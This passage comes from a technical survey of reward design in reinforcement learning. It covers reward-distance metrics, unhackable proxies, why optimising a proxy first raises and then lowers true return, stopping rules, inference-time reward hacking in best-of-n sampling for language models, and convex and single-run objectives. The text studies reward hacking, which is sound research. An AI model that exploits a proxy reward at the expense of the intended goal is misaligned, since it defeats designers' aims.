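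for any two policies such that π₂ has at least as high a proxy return as π₁. Here J is the true return, and U depends on the environment and the chosen metric but not on the rewards. There is also a matching lower bound. For any two rewards, some such change loses at least L · (max J − min J) · d, with another positive constant L. The distance is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies alike, and any other distance with both bounds can differ from a STARC metric only by constant factors.

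### Knowing the transition law

A STARC distance holds for one environment, because its first step depends on the transition probabilities. The forerunner of these metrics avoids this. In EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove shaping without using the transition law. They replace R(s,a,s') with

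R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄

where m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, with the action and next state drawn from fixed distributions, and m̄ is the average of m over states. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two resulting rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions.

The difference matters for the rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, −2, 3, 4). The second is the first plus the table (0, −2, 2, 4), which is pure shaping in the original environment, so the STARC distance between the two rewards is zero in that environment. Their EPIC distance is also zero if only the four possible transitions count, but it is 0.70, almost the same as for two uncorrelated rewards, if all eight combinations of state, action and next state count equally. The larger figure is a useful warning if the environment might change. If moves out of state 1 start to fail half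 the time, the best policy under the first reward is to keep trying to reach state 2, while the best policy under the second is never to leave state 1.

EPIC also has a regret bound, which holds even in unseen environments, but it covers only the loss from optimising one reward fully instead of the other. Its constant is so large that, in the two-state example with uniform coverage, the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below 0.01. No lower bound can hold in every environment, because if actions don't affect where the agent goes and rewards depend only on the state, all policies have the same return, however different the rewards are.

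EPIC includes impossible transitions, which is a problem for learned rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this tests a reward model on transitions unlike its training data, where the model's values are inaccurate. The paper's proposed distance, DARD, uses the transition law to avoid this. Skalse and colleagues reply that DARD has no proven regret bound and can still depend on impossible transitions.

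### Estimating the distance

A STARC metric can be estimated from samples of the environment, without a formula for its transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues pick any policy, such as one that acts at random, and learn its value function V, the expected future reward from each state. They then replace the reward with the average of R(s,a,s') − V(s) + γV(s') over sampled next states, and use random transitions to estimate the sizes of the resulting rewards and the distance between them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that learning V takes much more computation than the sampling that EPIC and DARD need.

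One experiment compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC metric. The distance estimates were less reliable in Reacher, a simulated arm task. A randomly shaped copy of the true reward should have had distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. They ranked the rewards correctly, which is enough to choose between proxies, but they were too inaccurate to support a regret guarantee.

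All these distances also require the true reward, which a designer seldom has outside benchmarks. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), instead compares a reward's ranking of behaviours with a person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines the score, when there are no ties, as the number of pairs ranked alike minus the number ranked oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. If the person's preferences follow the true reward, our proxy scores a perfect 1 on the three corners. Adding the mixture brings the total to six pairs, one of which the proxy ranks oppositely, so the score falls to 2/3. A perfect score can therefore miss disagreements about behaviours the person wasn't asked to rank.

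### A wrong model of the environment

An agent with the right reward can still choose a bad policy if it plans with an inaccurate transition law, because the inaccuracy changes the polytope, though not the reward's direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition laws exploitable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The earlier proof does not apply here because returns are not linear in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares how the two returns respond to small changes in the action probabilities. The laws are exploitable if the returns ever respond in opposite directions. Otherwise, policies have the same ranking under both laws, provided neither law makes every return equal. The theorem about rewards follows as a special case, but the guarantee for finite sets has no counterpart for transition laws.

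The paper also limits the size of the reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, and let h = 1/(1−γ) be the effective planning horizon. Then the two laws cannot rank a pair of policies oppositely with both gaps in normalised return above

1 − 1/(1 + (h−1)δ).

At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01% allows reversals of about 0.01, while an error of 1% allows reversals of almost 0.5, nearly half the largest possible return. The bound is tight, so a model that looks accurate can be dangerous over a long horizon.

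### Whether unhackability is too strict

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that unhackability is clearly too restrictive because it requires the proxy to be equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. They prefer to judge a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a trusted policy. Skalse and colleagues also call their own definition "arguably too strict", since it counts tiny reversals as well as complex behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to find. In their example, an agent will not solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

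The objection is right about comparing proxies. Changing the proxy's last entry from 1.4 to 1.21 would cut the worst loss in the example from 0.067 to 0.003, but the pair would still be hackable. The theorem is more useful for showing that a designer who does not know the true reward cannot make a proxy safe under every possible improvement just by writing it more carefully. Skalse and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from limiting the available policies, limiting optimisation, or not relying on reward optimisation at all. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

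Recent work uses the definition of unhackability in these narrower ways. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition "particularly strict", but proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable if only a reference policy and the proxy's optimal policy are compared. The optimal policy's proxy return is at least as high as the reference policy's by definition, and a separate theorem shows that the same holds for the true return.

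*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the definition to training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects answers. The proxy reward counts all accepted answers, while the true reward counts only those that are correct. Suppose correct accepted answers rise from 40% to 50% of all answers, and wrong accepted answers rise from 5% to 20%. The share of accepted answers that are wrong then rises from 11% to 29%. This is not yet reward hacking, because the true return has also risen. It would become reward hacking if correct accepted answers became rarer while total acceptance kept rising.

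## Why optimising a proxy first helps and then harms

Whether training on a hackable proxy lowers the true return depends on the route training takes through the polytope. Often the true return rises for a while and then falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". Exam marks, for example, track what pupils know until they have strong enough reasons to cheat. Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically, derive a rule for stopping in time, and test the rule on small environments.

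### Turning at the edge of the polytope

The explanation assumes steepest ascent, which moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the proxy's parallel part, which lies in the polytope's plane. If θ is the projected angle between the two rewards, each unit of distance moved changes the true return by cos θ times the length of the true reward's parallel part. This change is positive whenever θ is below 90°, so even a poor proxy within that range helps at first.

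Eventually some entry of μ reaches zero and can go no lower. The path has hit a face of the polytope, and it then follows the proxy's projection onto that face. The proxy return still rises, but the true return falls if the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward.

This example uses the true reward (0, 0, 1, 1.2) from the previous section and a worse proxy, (0, 0, 1, 1.6). Their parallel parts are (−0.32, 0.14, 0.22, −0.04) and (−0.36, 0.22, 0.06, 0.08), which are about 30° apart. Training starts from the policy that picks stay and move with equal probability.

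| Point on the path | Occupancy measure | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125) | 0.275 | 0.325 |
| Edge between M and C | (0, 0.604, 0.188, 0.208) | 0.4375 | 0.521 |
| Corner C | (0, 0.667, 0, 0.333) | 0.400 | 0.533 |

On the first segment the agent mostly learns not to stay in state 1, which is right under both rewards. At the edge it always leaves state 1, so only its choice in state 2 can still change. The proxy slightly favours moving from state 2, so the path turns towards C, and the true return falls because the true reward favours staying.

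The better proxy of the previous section, (0, 0, 1, 1.4), is only 15° from the true reward. Under that proxy the path reaches the same edge but turns the other way, towards M, and the true return rises to 0.5. The path turns towards C instead once the last entry passes 1.5, where M and C tie and the angle is about 23°. Karwowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their own two-state example, where the true return began to drop once the proxy passed a critical angle and the optimal policy jumped to a different corner.

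At the first face, the true return can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the face's normal, the direction at right angles to the face. In the example these angles are 30° and 7°. Meeting this condition does not guarantee a fall. A true reward of (0, 0, 1, 2.2) would also be about 30° from the proxy, but on the other side, and its return would rise all the way to C.

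Further optimisation makes a fall in true reward more likely, because the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. If a later segment were steeper than an earlier one, a straight line from the start of the earlier segment to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier segment. The polytope is convex, so it contains that line, and steepest ascent would have taken it. Later segments therefore run closer to right angles with the proxy, where a smaller error in the proxy is enough to make the true reward fall.

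### When to stop

Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but knows that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the proxy's parallel part)

where distance is the straight-line distance between occupancy measures. (The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem and its corollary have it right.)

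To prove this, let φ be the angle between the step and the proxy. The left-hand side is then cos φ times the length of the proxy's parallel part. A true reward within θ of the proxy is at most φ + θ away from the step. The step lowers that reward's return only if the angle between them exceeds 90°, which is possible exactly when φ > 90° − θ, or cos φ < sin θ. As long as the inequality fails, the step does not lower the return of any reward within θ of the proxy.

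In the example, the proxy gain per unit of distance is 0.434 on the first segment and 0.053 on the second. The threshold for θ = 30° is 0.217, so optimisation stops at the edge, with a true return of 0.4375 instead of 0.40. This is 0.0625 short of the 0.5 available at M. A general bound allows a shortfall of up to 0.35 here, so it is too loose to help much.

Karwowski and colleagues also conclude that if the gain per unit of distance keeps decreasing, the rule picks the point on the path with the best worst-case true return. A second method searches all policies, including those off the path. Within the polytope's plane, it splits the occupancy measure into a part along the proxy's direction and a part perpendicular to it, and maximises the length of the first minus tan θ times the length of the second. Every local maximum of this objective is also a global maximum. The objective resembles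 Safe RLHF's penalty for moving far from a reference model, but it penalises only movement the proxy doesn't reward.

### How often the true return drops

To see how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues generated environments small enough to solve exactly:

- grids of up to 14 × 14 cells, with two terminal corners
- grids with a cliff, where an agent next to the edge slips with probability 0.5
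- random transition laws with 2 to 512 states and 2 to 4 actions
- trees of depth 2 to 9, in which half the leaves end the run and the others lead back to the root.

The experiments varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 and set between 10% and 90% of the reward values to zero. Each environment had two random rewards. One served as the true reward, and blending it with the other in different proportions gave ten proxies at a range of distances from the true reward.

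Steepest ascent itself would have taken too much computation, so they approximated it in two ways. In one, they gave the agent an entropy bonus and gradually reduced it. In the other, they used Boltzmann-rational policies with less and less randomness. They measured the size of a drop as the highest true return reached during optimisation minus the final one, with returns scaled to run from 0 to 1.

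A drop occurred in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, with little difference between the two methods. Most drops were small. In a follow-up on random environments, drops tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.29) and earlier for more distant proxies. Drops were slightly smaller for short-sighted agents, and the number of states had no clear effect.

The 19.3% shows that the pattern can arise without a contrived environment or an intelligent search for loopholes, since a random error in the reward and a polytope with faces are enough to produce it. But the figure depends on how the rewards were drawn, and designers don't write rewards by blending the right one with random numbers, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

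### What stopping costs

With the stopping rule, there were no drops. This confirms that the rule was implemented correctly more than it tests the theory, since the theorem guarantees no drops for any sequence of policies if θ is right. The true return lost by using the rule, compared with optimising the proxy fully, is more informative. The table gives this loss in per cent for the entropy method, with negative values indicating gains.

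| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10 | 0.1 | −43 |
| Tree | 20 | 10 | −49 |
| Grid, random rewards | 29 | 21 | −21 |
| Grid, rewards along a path | 41 | 36 | −62 |
| Cliff | 44 | 44 | −14 |

In the random environments half the runs lost almost nothing, while in the cliff environment a typical run lost nearly half. Karwowski and colleagues call these losses somewhat surprising. They occur because the rule stops as soon as continuing would lower the return under any reward within the angle, even if it would raise the return under nearly all the others. If the true reward in the two-state example were (0, 0, 1, 2.2), stopping at the edge would give a return of 0.646 instead of 0.733.

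Even in the runs where a drop would have occurred, stopping often gave up more return than it saved. According to a line fitted to those runs, stopping breaks even when the drop is about 0.21, or a fifth of the whole range of returns, though the runs scatter widely around the line. The method therefore suits cases where a fall in true return would be much worse than a missed gain of the same size, and Karwowski and colleagues also recommend it for such cases.

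The policy at the stopping point can also be quite random. In the example, the agent always leaves state 1 but moves in state 2 with probability 0.53. In the discussion under an online summary by Karwowski and colleagues, one reader pointed out that such an agent is hard to predict, and that a guarantee about the average true return still allows very poor individual runs. Limits on expected cost have the same weakness.

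### Where the angle comes from

The guarantee holds only if θ is an upper bound. If θ is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. In the example, any bound between about 7° and 90° stops the path at the same place, but a designer who set the bound at 5° would continue to C and lose true return. A bound that is too high is safe but can stop training earlier than necessary.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the accuracy of the method that learned the proxy, or from a small number of expensive evaluations by experts. John Wentworth objected in the same online discussion that Goodhart's law is about failures of generalisation, and that assuming a bound on the error assumes this problem away. In the standard stories of Goodhart's law, the proxy is completely wrong in some region that nobody had considered, rather than slightly wrong everywhere. For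 example, a bounty on dead snakes works until people start to farm snakes.

A reply on the paper's behalf largely accepted this. The projected angle gives every state-action pair the same weight, whereas people judge a proxy by the behaviour they have seen, so two rewards can look close on that behaviour and still be far apart in angle. In the two-state example, the proxy is wrong only about moving out of state 2, which M never does, so a designer who had only watched M would find no error and might assume a very small angle. The theory correctly predicts what happens next if the designer has the correct angle, but it doesn't provide that angle.

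It can, however, show when a designer needs more information. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure that optimises the current proxy up to the stopping point, consults an expensive source for a more accurate proxy and a tighter bound, and then continues optimising. They prove that it reaches the best policy for the true reward if the source's errors shrink to zero. In the example, training would pause at the edge, where the choice between M and C depends on whether moving out of state 2 is worth more than 1.5. The designer can answer that without knowing the exact value. Under the true reward it is not, so the path turns towards M.

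The rule is harder to apply in large problems. The designer has to estimate occupancy measures, either from many runs or by solving a large system of equations, and also needs the proxy's projection, which takes a lot of computation to find exactly.

### Other routes through the polytope

Training algorithms usually adjust a policy's parameters, not its occupancy measure. Karwowski and colleagues expect most of these algorithms to roughly follow steepest ascent, but other researchers doubt this for deep learning. One commenter thought reinforcement learning on language models was "probably extremely dissimilar" to direct ascent on occupancy measures.

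In the two-state example, the exact route matters little. With an entropy bonus that gradually shrinks, the true return peaks at about 0.43 and then falls to 0.40. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar, 2024) studies a method that measures distance in the polytope differently, so that changing a small entry counts as a long move. Its path curves gradually and approaches the faces without hitting them. In the example, the true return along this path peaks at about 0.42 before falling to 0.40. All these routes end at C because C is the proxy's optimum.

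The route matters much more when a policy starts out with very unequal probabilities, as a language model does. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models with rewards, on a single prompt. In the simplest case, each response y has its own score, which determines its probability π(y), and the score grows at the rate

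π(y) · [r(y) − average reward]

Steepest ascent on occupancy measures has no factor π(y), so it treats rare and common responses alike. Softmax policy gradient does have this factor, so it can favour a common mediocre response over a rare good one. Suppose three responses have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 and starting probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.49. The average reward is 0.26, and under softmax policy gradient the score of the response with reward 0.5 initially grows about 16 times as fast as that of the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that this attraction to mediocre responses can stall training for an arbitrarily long time.

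If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of 0, that response's score starts to fall while the best response's score rises, so training on the wrong reward can work better than training on the right one. The projected angle between the proxy and the true reward is 30°, the same as in the harmful example above. So although an angle limits the damage a proxy can do, we can't use it alone to predict how well a given algorithm will do with that proxy from a given start.

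Shang and colleagues also find that errors on responses with a low starting probability have little effect over a fixed training time. But for this to hold in longer training, the starting probability must be exponentially smaller, so the result gives little reassurance about long runs. They too work in a simplified setting, with exact gradients and a simple form of policy. In their experiments with real language models, measures of reward quality that account for harmfulness usually predicted training results better than plain ranking accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

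### Finding the peak

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about limited optimisation without using the polytope. If a proxy conveys only limited information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it does worse than one that ignores it. Yet under a mild condition, for any amount of information, there is some proxy with which an agent of suitably limited capability raises the true reward above its present level. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". It shows only that such a proxy and limit exist, so a designer still has to find the right limit.

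The point where more optimisation starts to harm is fairly easy to find in best-of-n sampling, a common way of using reward models. A language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy reward is chosen, so a larger n means more optimisation. Suppose a response's true quality equals its percentile under the proxy, written as a fraction, up to 0.9, and is zero above that. The expected quality of the chosen response is then n/(n+1) · 0.9ⁿ⁺¹, which rises from 0.41 for one response to a peak of 0.49 for three, then falls to 0.29 for ten.

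Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for best-of-n and some related methods, as optimisation increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, a simple search can find the peak. In a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random but favours high proxy scores, the peak comes where the true reward and the proxy percentile have zero covariance across the chosen responses. This corresponds to the point where a path through the polytope becomes perpendicular to the true reward.

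They tested this on 60,000 responses from a small language model, using a proxy whose scores were wrong only for the top-scoring responses. When the top 5% were affected, the softer method with the best setting gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, once n reached about 50. In a second test, they trained small proxy models on scores from a separate reward model, which stood in for the true reward. With some of these proxies, true reward rose to a peak as optimisation increased, and they could find that peak by tuning. Other proxies didn't match the true reward from the start, and for those the best setting was no optimisation.

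Unlike the stopping rule, this method doesn't need a bound on the angle or have to guard against every reward the designer might have meant. But it does need true scores for a sample of responses, including some of the high-scoring ones that the proxy gets wrong.

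## Objectives that are not linear in occupancy

So far, proxy and true returns have both been weighted sums of occupancies. Some goals depend only on the occupancy measure but are not linear in it. A designer may want an exploring agent to spread its visits widely, or an imitator to match a target distribution. With several rewards, a designer may want each return to reach a threshold, or may care most about the lowest return.

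In the two-state example, let J₁ be the share of time spent staying in state 2 and J₂ the share spent staying in state 1. These are the returns of the rewards R₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) and R₂ = (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Goal | Quantity to maximise | Best occupancy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Spread visits over all pairs | Entropy, −Σ μ(s,a) log μ(s,a) | (0.28, 0.42, 0.18, 0.12) |
| Match an achievable target μ* | −Σ [μ(s,a) − μ*(s,a)]² | μ* |
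| Meet thresholds | Number of returns that reach 1/4 | Any with J₁ ≥ 1/4 and J₂ ≥ 1/4 |
| Maximise the worst return | min(J₁, J₂) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) |

Entropy here means the entropy of the whole table, not the entropy of action choices used in earlier sections. For any Markov reward, at least one corner is optimal, but the worst return is 0 at all three corners and reaches its maximum of 1/3 elsewhere.

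### A reward that moves with the policy

If the objective is to maximise a concave function F of μ, every local maximum is global because the polytope is convex. Zahavy and colleagues call this problem a convex MDP because they minimise the convex function −F. Every row of the table except the threshold count fits this description.

A concave function is the lower envelope of its tangent planes, and each tangent plane is the return of some Markov reward plus a constant. The problem is therefore

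max over μ, min over R of [ Σ μ(s,a)R(s,a) + ψ(R) ]

where ψ(R) is the constant that makes the plane touch F. This is a game between a player who chooses the policy and an opponent who chooses the reward. The opponent's best reply to μ is the plane that touches F at μ, so the reward is the gradient of F there. In a simple version, each round sets the reward to the gradient at the average occupancy of all policies so far, then finds the best policy for that reward.

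For min(J₁, J₂), the gradient is the reward function for whichever return is lower. Suppose the agent starts with S, where J₁ = 0 and J₂ = 1. The reward is then R₁, so the agent switches to M. The average of S and M has J₁ = 1/4 and J₂ = 1/2, so the agent follows M again. The average is now (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), which is optimal. If the game continues, the agent keeps switching between S and M while the average stays near the optimum.

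Zahavy and colleagues prove that with suitable methods for the two players, the average policy's error after K rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. Reward is therefore "enough" in the sense that any algorithm for ordinary rewards can serve as a subroutine for the harder problem. But they also prove that for some convex MDPs, no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies. For instance, when the objective is entropy, the gradient at the optimum in the example is about (0.28, −0.14, 0.70, 1.12). With this gradient as the reward, S, M and C all have return 0.28, so an agent that received only this final reward could follow any policy and still be optimal.

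Several methods from earlier sections are versions of this game. In GAIL, the discriminator supplies the changing reward. Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin algorithm is a variant of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way to optimise over a convex set. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) handles the worst of several expected losses, even when the losses change arbitrarily between episodes and the learner doesn't know the transition law. Its algorithm chooses each new occupancy measure by balancing low loss against closeness to the previous one.

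When F is not concave, the game gives only upper and lower bounds on the optimum. Learning a set of skills that visit different states is one such case. Zahavy and colleagues show that DIAYN, a method for this task, maximises the same kind of divergence that GAIL minimises.

### Gradient methods for larger problems

Keeping a list of policies is awkward with neural networks. Milosevic and Scherf point out that actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside an estimate of its value, already improve the policy in small steps. Over a small step, any smooth F is nearly linear, so these methods can use the gradient at the current policy as the reward. Q-learning does not work without modification, because the equation it solves describes the best policy for a fixed reward. Milosevic and Scherf tested this approach on a 5 × 5 grid, where two policies had to differ as much as possible while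 together staying close to a given policy's behaviour.

F may be concave in μ without being concave in the policy's action probabilities. Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, explain why gradient steps on the policy can still find the global optimum. Moving from any suboptimal point of the polytope straight towards the optimum immediately improves F. If a small move in the polytope always corresponds to a small change of policy, some nearby policy is better, so the gradient cannot be zero in every available direction. Under this condition, the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε³.

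The condition can fail when the agent never visits some state. Suppose the goal is to maximise J₁, and the agent never leaves state 1 but would leave state 2 at once. Changing what it does in only one of the states leaves J₁ at zero, so the gradient is zero, even though M has J₁ = 1/2. This failure doesn't occur if the agent sometimes starts in state 2.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends guarantees to large state spaces. It notes that an earlier result for such spaces guaranteed only a near-zero gradient, up to approximation error. The new guarantee covers the quality of the solution, but it applies to a mixture of policies rather than a single policy. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the case where the function F itself has an uncertain parameter.

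### Rankings that a fixed reward can express

A designer with several goals may still hope to combine them into one reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank all policies using only their returns J₁, …, J_k under k rewards. They show that if some Markov reward gives the same ranking as such a rule, then so does a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k with fixed weights.

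The proof uses occupancy measures. If two policies agree on all k returns, the rule ranks them equally, so an equivalent reward R must give them equal returns too. Therefore, if we start from a point inside the polytope of occupancy measures and move in a direction that leaves all k returns unchanged, the return of R cannot change either. By linear algebra, the return of R must be a weighted sum of the k returns, plus a constant.

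Skalse and Abate compare this with a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. If a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate need a separate proof for their theorem because an MDP can have infinitely many trajectories and its policies can produce only some distributions over them.

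The theorem excludes most other ways to combine goals:

- **Max-min** ranks policies by their worst return. In the example, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) and (1/4, 3/8, 3/8, 0) tie with a worst return of 1/4, but their midpoint has a worst return of 5/16. Under a Markov reward, the midpoint of two tied points always ties with them. The only exception is when one reward gives the lowest return under every policy.
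- **Lexicographic** rules rank by J₁ and use J₂ only to break ties. An equivalent reward could never reverse R₁'s ranking, so by the theorem on hackable pairs it would have to rank policies exactly as R₁ does. It could then never break a tie. With two rewards, the exceptions are cases where one is trivial or where they rank policies in the same or opposite orders.
- **Threshold** rules count how many returns reach their thresholds. The count has only a few possible values, whereas a non-trivial Markov reward has a continuous range of returns. The exception is when no policy change can cross a threshold.
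- **Constrained** rules rank by J₁ until it reaches a threshold and by J₂ after that. They fail too, unless the two rewards are equivalent or the threshold never separates policies.

The last item explains why even the correct multiplier in a constrained MDP does not reproduce the designer's preferences, as in the earlier tie between S and M.

### Ranking all policies or choosing the best one

These results require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. A weaker standard requires only that the desired policy be optimal. Any deterministic stationary policy meets this standard, because a designer can assign a reward of 0 to the policy's actions and −1 to all others. For M, this reward is (−1, 0, 0, −1).

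Even the weaker standard excludes some goals. Skalse and Abate show that any Markov reward has a set of allowed actions in each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only those actions. So no reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors equally often the only optimal policy. Nor can a reward express the goal of always going in the same direction, whichever direction that is, because mixtures of two acceptable policies would also be optimal. In the example, if the max-min optimum is optimal for a reward, so are S and M.

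Skalse and Abate prefer the ranking standard because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training produces. Suppose the true reward is (1, 0, 3, 0), which gives returns of 1 for S, 1.5 for M and 0 for C. The reward (−1, 0, 0, −1) has the same optimum, M, but ranks C above S, so training that stops early could produce the worse of the two. The construction also requires the designer to know the right policy in advance, which defeats much of the purpose of a reward.

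The argument for the weaker standard is that designers usually don't need a full ranking of policies. A designer who wants a limit respected may not care how the reward orders two policies that both break it badly. When a linear programme can solve the problem exactly, only the top of the ranking matters. Under the ranking standard, as under unhackability, a tiny error counts as a complete failure. Skalse and Abate leave open how much true value is lost when a single reward approximates a multi-objective ranking, which may be the more useful question when training is imperfect.

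### The average of many runs and a single run

The value of a function of μ depends on behaviour averaged over infinitely many runs. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) object in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* that a trading strategy or a medical treatment may get only one run. Each run has its own occupancy table, and μ is the average of these tables. Applying a nonlinear objective to each table and then averaging the results can give a different value from applying it to μ, whereas the order makes no difference for a linear objective.

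The three behaviours that share the occupancy measure (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0) show the gap. Suppose the target is to spend 1/4 of the time staying in state 2, and the error is the squared difference from 1/4.

| Behaviour | Share in a single run | Error of the average | Average error per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss once | 0 or 1/2 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Keep trying | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 0 | 0.0375 |
| Wait | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

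By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex error is never below the error of the average. This gap can also change which policy is best. The stationary policy that maximizes min(J₁, J₂) leaves state 1 with probability 1/2 at each step and then stays in state 2. The lower of its two returns is 1/3 when each is averaged over runs. If we instead take the lower return within each run and then average, this policy scores 1/12, while a policy that waits one step before moving scores 1/4.

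Skalse and Abate suggest that a max-min agent may need to remember how much of each reward it has already collected. That is true when the minimum is taken within each run, but not for the rule they define, which compares expected returns. Every achievable occupancy measure, including the best one, has a stationary policy that produces it.

The solution of a convex MDP can do particularly badly on single runs. The game returns an average of policies, and an agent that draws one of these policies for each run behaves like the agent that tosses once, which has the largest error per run.

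Mutti and colleagues show that the gap affects entropy, matching and diverse skills, but not linear rewards with limits on average cost. They bound the loss from optimising the average objective when the agent will get only n runs. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss is at most

4LT · √( 2|S| log(4T/δ) / n )

where T is the number of steps per run, |S| is the number of states and L measures how steeply the objective can change. Because the loss can be large when n is small, they also computed the best policies for a single run in three tiny environments and compared them with the best policies for the average over 1,000 runs.

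In the six-step exploration test, the single-run policy visited the three states equally often every time. The other policy randomised in every state and sometimes visited them unevenly. In the 12-step imitation test, the single-run policy always matched a target of 1/3 and 2/3 exactly, while the other sometimes missed it. The single-run policy also did better in a test with a risk-averse objective. Mutti and colleagues chose simple environments to show that the gap can arise easily, so the results do not show how large it usually is.

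They also suggested that the gap fades when runs last for ever. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that the gap remains with discounting, because early steps keep most of their weight however long the run is. For strongly convex errors, the gap is at least a constant times the variance of the occupancies between runs, divided by the number of runs. For the squared error above, it equals the variance divided by the number of runs, so using ten runs instead of one reduces the error of tossing once from 0.0625 to 0.00625.

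Without discounting, the gap disappears if every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states, because one endless run then visits those states in the expected proportions. The gap can remain if a run may end up, by chance, in any of several such sets. Santos and colleagues credit Derman with pointing out in 1970 that optimising a function of single-run averages differs from optimising a function of expected averages.

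### Planning for a single run

Mutti and colleagues optimise for one run by making the whole history part of the state. The nonlinear objective then becomes an ordinary reward at the end of the run, and standard methods apply. But the state space grows exponentially with the length of the run.

In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) replace the history with a running table of discounted visits. The agent can then see which state-action pairs it has visited too little, much as it could see from the remaining safety budget whether it could still move. They prove that policies that depend on the time step can beat all stationary ones, and that policies that depend on the history can beat both.

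The running table is easier to update than a full history, but the problem is still NP-hard, even for smooth convex objectives. The proof turns the subset-sum problem into an MDP. At each step, the agent decides whether to include a number in a sum, and the objective is the squared difference between the sum and a target. A single run can reach zero error only if some subset of the numbers adds up exactly to the target. If only the average sum matters, the problem is easy, because the agent can include every number with the same probability, chosen so that the average sum equals the target.

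Santos and colleagues therefore search for a good action at each step instead of computing a complete policy in advance. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current state and running table. The table below gives the average single-run objective with 4,000 search iterations per step, where lower is better. FrozenLake, Taxi and MountainCar are standard test environments.

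| Task | Random policy | Best policy for the average | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration, MountainCar | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, MountainCar | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Worst of three costs, small MDP | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

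In the exploration tasks, the best policy for the average did only slightly better than acting at random, and most of the improvement came from planning for the run in progress. However, the search needs a simulator of the environment, and the running table has one entry per state-action pair, which may be impractical in large problems.

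## Objectives that depend on history or on what could have happened

A running table of visits provides enough memory for goals about how often things happen in a run. Other goals depend on the order in which things happen, or on options the agent never takes. An occupancy measure records neither, but how much this matters depends on which policies the agent can follow.

### Stationary policies and policies with memory

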